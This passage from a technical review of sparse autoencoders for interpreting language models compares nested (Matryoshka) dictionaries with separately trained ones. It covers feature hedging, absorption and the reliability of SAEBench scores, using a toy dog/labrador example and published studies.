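### Why a second atom can't repair the first

Suppose we keep the tilted atom and its values, then add a second atom. The first atom adds a small amount of "labrador" to other dogs, which should have none, and not enough to labradors. These two errors point in exactly opposite directions, so a second atom with non-negative values can correct only one of them. Correcting the error on labradors is better, and leaves an average error of 0.025. A pair chosen from scratch, such as f₁ and f₂, leaves no error.

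| Dictionary | Average squared error | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.100 | 0.4 |
| Tilted atom | 0.070 | 0.4 |
| f₁ and f₂ | 0 | 0.5 |
| f₁ and an atom along f₁ + f₂ | 0 | 0.4 |
| Tilted atom and the best second atom | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| The same, with a signed second value | 0 | 0.8 |
| Tilted atom and two more atoms | 0 | 0.8 |

The error occurs because values cannot be negative and only two atoms are allowed. Relaxing either constraint removes it. If the second atom's value can be negative, that atom can add "labrador" where it is missing and subtract it where there is too much. Adding a third atom that points in the opposite direction to the second has the same effect. Both changes restore accuracy but not efficiency, because they raise the active count from 0.5 to 0.8.

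Letting the first latent change its value when the second is added doesn't help. With non-negative values, two atoms can rebuild only the activations that lie in the wedge between them. The tilted atom forms one edge of that wedge, and f₁ and f₁ + f₂ lie on opposite sides of that edge, so the wedge can't contain both. In the earlier punctuation example, the limit of one active latent caused the problem instead.

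Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves a more general version of both problems for dictionaries with non-negative values and an L1 penalty. If an optimal dictionary has a "dog" atom but no "labrador" atom, its "dog" atom must include some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are orthogonal. Dorrell also describes work by Sun and colleagues, who found that in SAEs with non-negative values, latents that fire on 10 to 50 per cent of tokens come in pairs with opposite atoms, like the second and third atoms above. The pairs disappear when the SAE allows negative values.

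### Absorption pulls the other way

In the table, the atoms f₁ and f₂ give an exact reconstruction with 0.5 active latents per token, but f₁ and f₁ + f₂ need only 0.4. The second pair uses one fewer latent on each labrador token, because the "labrador" atom already includes the "dog" direction and the "dog" latent can stay off. The second pair also has a lower L1 penalty, since its latent values sum to 0.44 per token on average instead of 0.50.

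Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect absorption in *A is for Absorption*. A latent that seems to track a general feature fails to fire in some cases because a more specific latent has taken over the general feature's direction there. They reproduced the effect in a toy SAE with four latents for four features, so the cause was not a shortage of latents. The SAE recovered all four features when they fired independently. When one feature (the child) could fire only alongside another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present.

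The same fault appeared in every language model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. In one Gemma Scope SAE, a latent fires on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's atom is only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's atom, but the latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Removing the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but had no significant effect if the "starts with S" component was first taken out of its atom.

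Absorption harms anyone who uses only the first part of a dictionary. On its own, the absorbed "dog" latent from the efficient pair reconstructs dogs other than labradors perfectly, but it doesn't reconstruct labradors at all. Its error is 0.200, nearly three times the error of the best single atom.

The two faults have opposite effects on the parent latent:

| "Dog" latent | Value on another dog | Value on a labrador | Weight on f₂ in the encoder |
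|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hedged | 0.96 | 1.25 | +0.29 |
| Absorbed | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Absorption gets worse as a dictionary grows, while hedging gets worse as it shrinks. The coarse levels of a nested dictionary are small dictionaries inside a large one, so they are prone to both problems.

### Measuring hedging in language models

To measure hedging, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new latents to trained SAEs. They trained the extended SAEs on another 250 million tokens and gave the originals the same extra training for comparison. An old atom should lose any part of a feature that a new latent takes over. Their "hedging degree" is how far the old atoms move along the new ones, minus the movement expected along random directions. It uses the atoms rather than the encoder because a parent that loses cases to absorption can keep the same atom.

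Tests at the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B covered SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was much higher at 4,096 latents and below, and none of the SAEs eliminated it. The number of active latents mattered far less than the width. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than those with an L1 penalty, possibly because the penalty discourages a latent from mixing in features that would make it fire more often.

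They also examined the effect of adding a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent fired on style sheets in web pages. Among the old latents, the one that lost the largest share of the new latent's direction tracked "rel", an HTML attribute that pages use to link to style sheets and other files. Before the addition, the "rel" latent had evidently included part of the style sheet feature, which appears with "rel" more often than any other.

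These results count against nesting at the widths people most want to read. The coarsest levels of the Matryoshka SAEs described earlier have between 128 and 2,304 latents. An SAE trained separately at such a width has heavily hedged atoms. To match its error, the coarse level must either contain similar mixtures, which interfere with the finer levels, or be an equally good dictionary that happens to extend well. Nobody has ruled out such a dictionary for real activations, but none exists in the dog example, because the best single atom is unique.

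### Balancing the two faults

A Matryoshka loss adds up the errors at all levels, so minimizing it can produce a compromise between levels. The table shows the best compromise for the dog example with levels of one and two atoms, when the coarse error is weighted by β and there is no sparsity penalty.

| Weight β on the coarse level | Tilt of the first atom | Coarse error | Fine error |
|---|---|---|---|
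| Close to 0 | 0° | 0.100 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 4° | 0.088 | 0.001 |
| 1 (standard Matryoshka) | 9° | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| Very large | 17° | 0.070 | 0.025 |

Separate dictionaries reach 0.070 and 0, and no weight achieves both. At equal weights, neither level matches its rival.

Chanin and colleagues gave each level its own value of this weight, β, in a design they call a balance Matryoshka SAE. They wanted cleaner latents more than lower error, so they looked for weights at which absorption and hedging cancel out. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect parent latent. When the children appeared on 2, 20 and 50 per cent of the parent's samples, no single weight worked for all three. At the best value found, 0.17, the parent latent still showed slight hedging towards the most common child and some absorption by the rarest.

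They then trained nested SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with levels of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. Each level's weight was a fixed multiple of the next one's, so a multiplier of 0.75 gives weights of 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1. They trained ten SAEs for each multiplier and scored them on tests of individual latents. One test measures how well the best single latent identifies a known concept. Another checks whether removing a few latents disrupts one concept without affecting others.

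A multiplier of about 0.75 did better than an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE on both tests and on a measure of feature splitting, and it still scored well on absorption. Higher multipliers did better on a related test, which uses latents to remove an unwanted association from a classifier, but the reasons are unexplained. These results are decent evidence that equal weights are not the best choice for clean latents. They don't show that balancing closes the gap in fidelity, because it can only move error from one level to the other, as in the dog example.

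### The price of unmixed atoms

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, add polysemanticity to rate and distortion. They score each atom as 1 − cos² of the angle between it and its closest true feature, then average the scores over the dictionary. A dictionary of pure features scores 0, while the tilted "dog" atom scores 0.08.

Their most general theorem is that a stricter limit on mixing can never reduce the number of active latents needed for a given error, or the lowest error possible with a given number of latents. This is because a stricter limit leaves fewer dictionaries to choose from. The theorem holds for any data, but a stricter limit may leave both quantities unchanged.

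To get a definite price, they assume that the true features are orthogonal, that each is either fully present or absent, that atoms are plain sums of features, and that there is no bias. If every atom is a single feature, then

$$\text{error}+\text{active latents}=\text{average number of features present}.$$

Each latent that fires removes exactly one unit of error. In the dog example, a pure dictionary's error and average number of active latents add up to at least 0.5. The atom f₁ alone has an error of 0.1 and uses 0.4 latents, and f₁ with f₂ has no error and uses 0.5. The absorbed pair falls below this limit because it has no error and uses 0.4 latents. A pure dictionary needs 25 per cent more active latents to be as accurate.

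The second theorem generalises this. If no pure dictionary within a given limit on active latents is as accurate as the best mixed one, then any pure dictionary that matches it must exceed the limit by an amount that the equation gives. The theorem assumes that a gap exists and establishes only its size. The best amount of mixing depends on the size of the dictionary, so levels of different sizes in a nested dictionary can need different atoms even when they describe the same features.

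### Correlation or co-occurrence

Mencattini and colleagues also dispute the explanation of hedging in *Feature Hedging*. They argue that the cause is how often features occur together, whether or not they are correlated. They mention a counterexample in which hedging occurs at zero correlation but not at strong correlation. Their appendix doesn't give the details, but such an example is easy to construct from their formulas.

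Suppose a dictionary has only two atoms, which can fire at once, to represent three features, A, B and C. It can represent B and C and leave out A, or it can replace the B atom with an A + B atom that fires when both features are present. By their formula, the mixed atom is better exactly when A is present on more than half of the tokens that have B.

A mixed dictionary can have a lower error than a pure one even when the features are uncorrelated. For three independent features that each appear on 60 per cent of tokens, the error is 0.48 for the mixed dictionary and 0.60 for the pure one. If instead B appears on 10 per cent of tokens and A on 4 per cent, always with B, their correlation is 0.61, but the pure dictionary has the lower error because A is present on only 40 per cent of B's tokens.

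However, the first half of this counterexample assumes that the dictionary has no bias, and the second assumes that an atom must include all of feature A or none of it. With a bias, the dictionary could add A to every reconstruction, which lowers the error in the first case to 0.40 and beats the mixed atom. In the second case, an SAE could tilt its atom slightly towards A. Similarly, the best atom in the dog example tilts towards labradors even though they make up only a quarter of dogs. Standard SAEs have a bias and can tilt their atoms by any amount, so correlation is a better guide for them than co-occurrence, which is the better guide for dictionaries with no bias.

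They also argue that the same combination of pressures causes both hedging and splitting in narrow dictionaries, but their own comparison suggests that the two have more distinct causes. When both atoms may fire at once, an atom for A + B and another for B alone can never beat separate atoms for A and B, because the first pair represents B equally well but A less often. Splitting can win only when the dictionary may use just one latent at a time. This fits *Feature Hedging*, which attributes hedging to too few atoms and absorption to sparsity pressure.

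### Families with several children

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, ask when describing a family of features by its parent alone gives a lower loss, where the loss is the squared error plus a penalty λ for each active latent. In their model, each child is the parent direction v plus a distinct part of length α, and v and the distinct parts are all orthogonal. When k children are active, the activation is k times v plus the k distinct parts.

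Using one latent per child costs λk, with no error. Using only the parent costs λ for the latent and α²k for the distinct parts that it misses. The parent is cheaper when

$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

They call the parent-only outcome absorption, but it is nearly the opposite of the fault with "short". In the parent-only outcome the parent replaces its children, whereas with "short" a child takes over some of the parent's cases. They note this difference. The formula has no finite threshold when k = 1, because a single child latent always has a lower loss than a parent latent that leaves an error. Many families in language have k = 1, since a token is usually a comma or a full stop, not both.

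For Matryoshka training, they argue that fixing the first atom to the parent direction lowers the threshold to α². Once the parent is active, another latent is worth its penalty only if it removes more than λ of error, and each child's distinct part removes α². Suppose two children are active, α² is 0.25 and λ is 0.4. Because λ is below the ordinary threshold of 0.5, an unconstrained dictionary uses two child latents and has no error. The nested dictionary keeps only the parent, since λ is above its threshold of 0.25, and has an error of 0.5. At λ = 0.2, the nested dictionary also has no error, but it needs three latents instead of two.

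Zhang and colleagues present this result as conditional because Matryoshka training might not align the first atom with the parent, and in their model it generally won't. The best single atom is the parent plus an equal share of every child. The tangent of its angle to the parent is α divided by the square root of the number of children, so with eight children and α = 0.5, the angle is 10 degrees. This is hedging again, although the angle shrinks as the number of children grows.

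Their synthetic tests agree with the first threshold in all 30 settings, but they compare the losses of the two strategies directly, so they check the algebra more than the behaviour of training. The SAEs they trained came close to the predicted switch in 12 of 16 settings. In public SAEs for a small model, Pythia-160m, a measure of family structure followed the predicted order on held-out word families, but they developed this measure after their preregistered one gave a correlation in the wrong direction. The formula is a useful account of one trade-off, but there is limited evidence so far that it governs real dictionaries.

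### What a larger dictionary adds and what it replaces

A nested dictionary can add atoms as it grows but cannot replace them. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) introduces SAE stitching, a method that shows how much ordinary SAEs replace latents as they grow. It inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error.

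Some latents reduce the error when added, so they capture information that the smaller SAE lacks. Leask and colleagues call these novel latents. Others, called reconstruction latents, increase the error because they duplicate information the smaller SAE already represents, and they help only if the experimenter removes their counterparts. Testing every combination would take too long, so the method sorts latents by the highest cosine similarity between their atoms and any atom in the smaller SAE. Latents below 0.7 for GPT-2, or 0.4 for Gemma, are classed as novel.

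The team used this to move step by step between GPT-2 SAEs with 768, 1,536, 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 latents. Adding the novel latents lowered the error but raised the number of active latents. Swapping groups of related latents then lowered both on average, making the description more accurate and shorter. A nested dictionary can't make these swaps, because the smaller SAE is the first part of the larger one only if the larger one keeps all the old latents and just adds novel ones.

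Splitting explains some of the swaps, but other latents in the larger SAE each resemble several latents in the smaller one. A small dictionary might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger one can have a latent for each of the nine combinations and represent the blue square with just one.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training meta-SAEs, which treat the atoms of an existing SAE as data and describe each as a sum of a few more basic atoms. A meta-SAE split a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These parts tended to resemble latents from smaller SAEs. This suggests that a large dictionary can sometimes contain compounds of simpler features found in a small one, which counts against the idea that finer levels only add detail.

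### The case that dictionaries do share a growing core

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, reach a much more hopeful conclusion. They assume that a model builds its activations from a fixed set of features, only a few of which are present at a time. They prove that a good enough dictionary of any size, with the right active count, approximately recovers the features that are each more common than all the features beyond its width combined, up to a constant factor. This set grows with the width. If it made up nearly the whole dictionary, nesting would lose almost no fidelity.

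The guarantee is much weaker than that. If feature frequency falls with the square of rank, the number of features it covers grows as the square root of the dictionary's width. For 65,536 latents, that is about 256 times a constant. The simulations recovered a far larger share, so the actual number may be much higher than the proof guarantees.

They tested the theory on two text embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector. About 70 per cent of the atoms in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. This is strong evidence against the view that larger dictionaries consist of ever finer fragments. But a match required a cosine similarity of only 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 45.6 degrees. The tilted "dog" atom and the atom along f₁ + f₂, which is 45 degrees from f₁, both match f₁ by that standard. An atom can therefore have a match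 at every larger size and still change enough to break the nesting.

Peng and colleagues also explain why general latents disappear and return as dictionaries grow. Suppose a family has a parent, "pet", and two children, "dog" and "cat". With one latent for the family, the best atom is a mixture close to "pet". With two, the best atoms are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires for all pets. With three, "pet", "dog" and "cat" can each have their own latent. In one series of SAEs, a latent for words starting with "a" fired on 96 per cent of the words starting with "ab" at width 512, 24 per cent at 2,048 and 95 per cent at 131,072.

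The dip went away when the smaller SAEs had the same active count as the largest. This suggests that much of what people call splitting comes from setting the active count too low, and it is the most encouraging practical result for nesting in this literature. A nested dictionary with a high enough active count could keep "pet" at every level, but it would still have to use either the mixture that suits the coarse level or the purer atom that suits the fine one.

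### Whether a worse reconstruction can be a better description

A defender of nested dictionaries can argue that the gap in error doesn't matter. A dictionary that starts with f₁ has 43 per cent more error at its first level than the best single atom, but f₁ is the model's actual "dog" feature, and adding f₂ makes the dictionary exact. The best single atom is tilted, and has lower error because it adds a little "labrador" to its reconstruction of every dog. Anyone who used it to strengthen "dog" in the model would also strengthen "labrador".

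*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) gives strong evidence against treating reconstruction error as the only goal. In 200 training runs on synthetic data with 256 known features in 64 dimensions, the SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the full set of features. In the best setting, an average of 3.6 per cent of the known features had their own close match among the learned features. A further 3,300 runs with a more common training method gave the same result.

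Arguments from optimal dictionaries, including the ones above, show which way the training objective pushes, but the same experiment suggests that a trained SAE may not reach the optimum. For two features like "dog" and "labrador", the theoretical optimum has one atom for the parent and one for the joint direction. None of the 3,500 runs produced an atom that met the test for such a merger. The setting was unfavourable to mergers, though, because the SAEs used a plain L1 penalty and the 200 original runs had 10 to 28 times as many active latents as the data had features.

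The harder problem for the defender is knowing which features are true. In the example, they are true by definition. In a real model, the data may not determine which features are true, even if the parent direction is known. A labrador at f₁ + f₂ can also be written as 1.5f₁ plus an atom along f₂ − 0.5f₁. Peng and colleagues point out that such alternatives fire on the same inputs and fit equally well. Leask and colleagues doubt that a single correct set of units exists, and suggest choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task.

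Tests of individual latents can help, but their value is uncertain. Mencattini and colleagues checked nine common metrics on public Gemma SAEs and found that only two, sparse probing and feature splitting, agreed even weakly with their theory. Their check may be too strict. The theorem concerns the best possible dictionary at each size, and trained SAEs can fall short of that optimum.

The defence therefore needs evidence from outside the reconstruction, such as how changing a latent affects the model's output. Even then, it would only justify accepting a loss of fidelity at the coarse level, without showing that there is no loss. Higher error isn't a sign of truth either, since the absorbed "dog" latent has twice the error of f₁ when read alone and misses every labrador.

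## Nested dictionaries measured against separately trained ones

Most published comparisons test a nested dictionary only at its full width. Two studies also compare its coarse levels with separate SAEs of the same width, but their results conflict on which reconstruct activations better. Nesting does better when every level can choose from the same atoms and only the number of active atoms changes.

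### The whole dictionary

Bussmann and colleagues trained their main Matryoshka SAEs on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 65,536 latents and 500 million tokens of text. They trained five, each with a different number of active latents from 20 to 320, and compared them with SAEs of six ordinary designs trained on the same data in the same order. With 40 active latents, the nested SAE explained 70 per cent of the variance and the BatchTopK SAE 72 per cent, so the nested SAE had about 7 per cent more squared error. The nested SAEs were also slightly worse with the other numbers of active latents.

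Nesting made a much larger difference to absorption. The team used a linear classifier, or probe, to find the direction that represents a token's first letter. They measured how often the latents for that letter failed to fire because a latent for one specific token fired instead. With 40 active latents, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the nested SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The nested SAE also needed only one latent per first letter on average, whereas BatchTopK spread the information over three.

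For example, in an ordinary SAE with 300 latents for a small model of children's stories, one latent fires on female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents for the same model, the matching latent no longer fires on "Lily", which now has its own latent. A nested SAE with 25,000 latents also has a latent for "Lily", but its general latent for female words still fires on "Lily".

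The atoms of a nested SAE also have less in common with one another. Bussmann and colleagues trained meta-SAEs on the atoms of dictionaries with 36,864 latents. These explained 55 per cent of the variance among BatchTopK atoms and 42 per cent among nested ones. This suggests that the nested dictionary has fewer compound atoms such as "red triangle".

Other tests measured how well latents match concepts that people can name. In sparse probing, a classifier tries to identify a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, using only the most relevant latent. Across 35 such tasks, the nested SAEs beat BatchTopK at every active count. They also beat all six ordinary designs on two concept-removal tests. One, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two attributes, for example because every nurse in its training data was a woman. The experimenter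 switches off the latents most associated with gender and checks whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. The other, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether switching off the latents for one class makes the classifier worse at recognising that class but not the others. As the team widened the dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,536 latents, the nested SAEs' scores held steady or rose on almost every test, while those of the ordinary designs often fell.

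Cao and colleagues compared several designs at layer 5 of a smaller model, GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents, 500 million tokens and active counts from 32 to 80. Matryoshka SAEs and their own Tree SAEs both had less absorption and splitting than an ordinary TopK SAE. The Tree SAE also reconstructed activations better than either of the others, even though it forbids some combinations of latents. This is possibly because TopK keeps the latents with the largest values, which are not always the most useful when atoms overlap. The Tree SAE fixes how many latents each layer of the tree may use, so weaker latents in the finer layers are still selected. However, Cao and colleagues scored only the complete tree, so their results don't show how faithful its upper layers are on their own.

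Nesting didn't help on models that play board games, where researchers know what a good dictionary should contain because they can see the position on the board. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on chess and Othello models and checked how well the latents matched features of the game, such as which piece is on which square. The nested SAEs did about as well as four other designs with up to 150 active latents, and slightly worse with more. The team gives this result less weight because the chess model's activations have only 512 coordinates, so 150 active latents is no longer very sparse. That is a fair reason to discount the decline above 150, but it doesn't explain why nesting gave no advantage when fewer latents were active.

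### Each level against its own rival

All of those scores describe the complete dictionary. To test the coarse levels, Bussmann and colleagues trained a nested SAE with levels of 2,304, 4,608, 9,216, 18,432 and 36,864 latents, and five separate BatchTopK SAEs with the same widths. They gave the separate SAEs 22, 25, 27, 29 and 32 active latents respectively, to match the number each level of the nested SAE actually used. This comparison is very close to the fair test described earlier.

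The separate SAEs explained more of the variance. They also damaged the model's predictions less when their reconstructions replaced the activations, though this gap narrowed as the levels got wider. So by the usual measure of error, this nested dictionary does not keep full fidelity. This agrees with the earlier argument that a good small dictionary is a poor starting point for a large one. The coarsest level has exactly as many latents as the activation has coordinates, and ordinary SAEs hedge heavily at that width.

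Peter and Søgaard got the opposite result. They worked at the second layer of Gemma-2-2B, with only 50 million training tokens and levels of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents. For each nested SAE they trained three separate TopK SAEs, one for each width, keeping the ratio of active latents to width fixed. On 100,000 test tokens, the nested SAEs reconstructed activations better than the separate ones at every width. The nested SAEs also did better on the model's prediction loss and on how well the distances between reconstructed activations matched the distances between the originals.

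In another comparison in the same paper, the advantage mostly disappears. At full width, the nested SAEs only "closely track" the ordinary ones across a range of active latent counts. With only their first 16,384 or 32,768 latents, they perform about as well as SAEs trained from scratch at those sizes. Together, the results support near equality more than a clear win for nesting.

### Cutting down an ordinary dictionary

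Peter and Søgaard also tested a method that takes much less compute: sorting an ordinary SAE's latents by mean squared activation and keeping only the top ones. It works to the extent that importance is concentrated in a few latents. They found that importance is roughly inversely proportional to rank, a relation they call the dictionary power law. On logarithmic axes, the slopes were between −1.03 and −1.27 for SAEs of three widths. The slopes for firing frequency were −1.00 to −1.20.

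If a dictionary of 65,536 latents had a slope of −1 throughout, the first quarter of them would hold about 88 per cent of the total squared activation. The larger SAEs had somewhat shallower slopes, so importance was spread more evenly across their latents, and cutting them to a given fraction of their width loses more.

The 65,536-latent SAE, sorted and cut to 16,384 latents, beat an SAE trained from scratch with 16,384 latents. The 32,768-latent SAE, cut to the same size, did better still. Peter and Søgaard attribute the difference between the two cut SAEs to feature splitting, because keeping only the most important fragments of a split latent loses part of the original feature.

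These results cast doubt on the separate SAEs as a standard of comparison. Half of a 32,768-latent dictionary is itself a 16,384-latent dictionary. If the SAE trained at that width had been close to the best possible, no trimmed dictionary could have beaten it with the same number of active latents. It probably needed more training or better settings, in which case the nested SAE's better result is much weaker evidence in its favor.

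Peter and Søgaard's own scaling formula adds to the doubt because it contradicts the direct comparison, in which the cut dictionary won. They fitted the formula to ordinary SAEs that they had sorted and cut to various widths. For 64 active latents, it predicts that a 65,536-latent SAE cut to 16,384 leaves roughly 25 to 35 per cent more variance unexplained than a complete SAE of 16,384 latents. The exact figure depends on whether the formula uses the active count from before or after the cut.

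### How easy the latents are to explain

Nested latents scored lower than those of an ordinary TopK SAE in two interpretability tests by Peter and Søgaard. In the first, a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote an explanation of a latent from examples of text on which it fires, then used the explanation to predict the latent's values on new text. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual values. Nested latents scored about the same as those of Google's Gemma Scope SAEs and well above those of an untrained SAE. In the second, simpler test, the model judged whether highlighted tokens really activate the latent, and the nested SAE scored only slightly lower than the ordinary one.

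The shortfall is in the finer levels. The average correlation was 0.74 for the coarsest level and 0.57 for the whole dictionary. This is encouraging for someone who mainly wants to read the coarse level, but the comparison doesn't include a separate SAE of the same width at each level. The coarse latents of a nested SAE also fire more often than the rest, and frequent latents may be easier to explain in any dictionary.

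Bussmann and colleagues found that their nested latents were about as easy to explain as those of BatchTopK, and easier than those of several other designs. They used GPT-4o mini as the judge and tested 1,000 latents from each SAE.

### Changing the training recipe

Bussmann and colleagues trained several 65,536-latent variants of their nested SAE on 200 million tokens each to find out which parts of the method matter.

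When each level's error was weighted by the number of latents it adds, the nested SAE preserved the model's predictions about as well as BatchTopK did, but did worse than the equally weighted version on absorption and spurious correlation removal. The researchers prefer equal weights because, in their longer runs, the difference in prediction loss disappeared for wide dictionaries with many active latents.

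The number of levels involves a similar trade-off. With three levels, the coarsest with 8,192 latents, the SAE preserved predictions better than the standard five-level version but had more absorption. With ten levels, starting at 384 latents, absorption was slightly lower than with five, but the SAE preserved predictions much less well and its latents were harder to explain. Requiring good reconstruction at more coarse levels seems to make the complete dictionary worse.

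In another variant, errors at the finer levels could no longer influence the coarse latents. This reduced absorption when few latents were active, but made the complete dictionary worse at preserving predictions, probing and removing spurious correlations. This result fits the earlier example of dogs and labradors, in which the best single atom left an error that a second atom couldn't repair.

The reported differences in concept removal may partly be due to chance. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained nested SAEs at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B with one to four randomly drawn levels at each step, in addition to the full width. Each version had 32,768 latents, with 100 active, and Chanin trained it three times from different random starting weights. Only seven of 34 scores differed between versions by more than chance would explain. Four of these measure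 reconstruction, two measure probing, and one measures how well a change to one attribute of an entity leaves its other attributes unchanged. For spurious correlation removal at its usual setting, the best number of levels was different in each of the three runs.

Chanin did not audit the absorption score, and the versions Bussmann and colleagues compared differed from each other more than these do. Bussmann and colleagues' findings about absorption and reconstruction are acceptable for now, but the concept removal experiments need repeated runs before anyone uses their results to choose a training recipe.

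### Nesting the active count

Balagansky and colleagues report a more favourable comparison for HierarchicalTopK, which gives every level the same 65,536 atoms and varies only how many are active on a token. They trained one such SAE on a billion tokens at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, for all active counts up to 128. They compared it with TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately for 32, 64 and 128 active latents, and with several SAEs of another type. The nested SAE explained at least as much variance as the separate ones at every active count.

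An ordinary SAE loses fidelity when a user lowers its number of active latents after training. HierarchicalTopK matched or beat the ordinary SAEs at every count tested up to 128, but lost its advantage above that. BatchTopK SAEs kept improving up to about 512 active latents, probably because their training includes tokens that use more latents than the average.

Nesting also made the latents easier to explain at high active counts. An ordinary SAE trained for 128 active latents was harder to interpret than one trained for 32, but the nested SAE had almost the same interpretability score at both. A finding by Balagansky and colleagues may explain this. In an ordinary TopK SAE, the more weakly a latent activates on a token, the more its atom resembles the others in the sum. In the nested SAE, this similarity falls as activation weakens, so the weaker latents are more likely to add something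 distinct.

This result is consistent with the failure of width nesting, because the coarse level loses much less here. A description with 32 active latents can use any of the 65,536 atoms, including a rare one that suits the token. Overlapping atoms can still cause a conflict between levels, but the conflict appears to be small in practice.

The researchers used the same learning rate and batch size for all their SAEs. Where the nested SAE did better than a separate one, the most likely explanation is that the nested loss made training easier, since an ideal SAE for 32 active latents can't do worse at that level than one that also has to work with 128.

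### When the true features are known

On real models, nobody can check whether a dictionary with more error has found better features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built artificial activations for which this can be checked. Their data have 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 present at a time. About two thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a child appears only with its parent and never with its siblings. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents so that, as with real models, there were more features than latents. The nested SAEs had levels of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents.

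The nested SAEs explained relatively little of the variance but recovered the features best. To score recovery, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched each latent to the feature with the closest direction and computed an F1 score, which is 1 if the latent fires exactly when the feature is present. The nested SAEs scored about 0.88, the highest of any design, and their atoms also matched the true directions most closely. Each result comes from five training runs, which hardly differed for most designs.

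This is the best evidence for the earlier argument for nesting that a worse reconstruction can be a better description. However, the SAEs still failed to extract all the available information. Ordinary classifiers with access to the correct labels reached an F1 score of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, which shows that the information was there.

This result has two limitations. The data contained trees of mutually exclusive features, which Matryoshka training was designed to handle. The nested SAEs usually still did better when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the depth of the trees, the correlations between features and several other properties, but every version of the data included some trees. The scores are also for the full width of 4,096 latents, not the first 128 or 512.

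Some of the nested SAEs' extra error may be fixable. At low active counts, many of their latents almost never fired. The standard remedy trains these dead latents to reduce the error of the complete dictionary. That is the wrong target for a latent in the first 128, because those 128 latents alone leave much more error than the complete dictionary does. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave each level its own version of the remedy. This left fewer dead latents and improved the SAEs, especially at low active counts, but didn't fully solve the problem.

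Matching pursuit, which nests by active count, by contrast explained the most variance but recovered features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the same features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, matching pursuit explained even more of the variance and recovered the features less well. It was evidently using accidental overlaps between atoms to reduce the error. HierarchicalTopK, which the benchmark didn't include, chooses its latents in one step, as ordinary SAEs do, so it may avoid this problem, but its low error alone doesn't prove that it recovers features well.

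### How far to trust the scores

Many of the scores for real models come from SAEBench, a standard suite of tests for SAEs. Chanin's audit checked six of these tests. A good test should give similar scores when repeated on the same SAE, better scores as training proceeds, and higher marks to SAEs that recover known features. The two concept-removal tests, on which nested SAEs had their clearest lead over every rival, did badly in the audit.

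Both tests require the experimenter to choose how many latents to switch off. With 500, scores on both tests fell during training, which would imply that SAEs get worse as they learn. With ten, the usual number, the score for spurious correlation removal still fell in both of the BatchTopK SAEs that Chanin followed through training. On artificial data, a perfect dictionary whose atoms were the true features scored lower on this test than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Scores on targeted probe perturbation had essentially no correlation with how closely the atoms matched the true features. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests. The case for unequal level weights in balance Matryoshka SAEs relied partly on these tests, so it is weaker too.

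The nested SAEs' lead in probing is better evidence than their lead in concept removal, because probing is the more reliable test. In its most dependable version, which uses 113 datasets, repeated runs on the same SAE varied by only about 0.2 per cent, so a difference of 0.008 in accuracy between two SAEs is enough to count as real. The threshold is 0.031 for spurious correlation removal at its usual setting, where scores averaged only 0.174. The original probing test, which uses fewer datasets, also tended to give higher scores to SAEs whose atoms matched the true features in artificial data.

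Automated interpretability passed some of the checks, since scores rose with training and repeated runs agreed closely, but it distinguishes poorly between SAEs. Chanin compared two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, with 50 or 100 active latents, and found that their scores differed by less than twice the random variation from one point in training to the next. A trained SAE scored 0.79, and one with random weights and the same number of active latents scored 0.69, so good SAEs don't have much room to differ. This may be why Peter and Søgaard found that nesting made latents harder to explain while Bussmann and colleagues found no difference.

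Probing and automated interpretability also don't test the atoms, because their scores depend only on when latents fire. Chanin shuffled the atoms of a public SAE, so that each latent added some other latent's direction to the reconstruction. The shuffled SAE was useless for reconstructing activations, yet its scores on these tests were practically unchanged. A nested SAE can therefore do well on them while its coarse level reconstructs activations badly, so they are useful alongside a test of fidelity but can't replace it.

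Reconstruction error was the steadiest measure in the audit. The spread in explained variance across the same four SAEs was about 14 times the random movement during training. The two-percentage-point gap at full width is therefore probably real, although it comes from a single pair of SAEs. The drop in absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 is also unlikely to be due to chance, because it is very large and agrees well with the results on GPT-2.

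### Why the studies disagree

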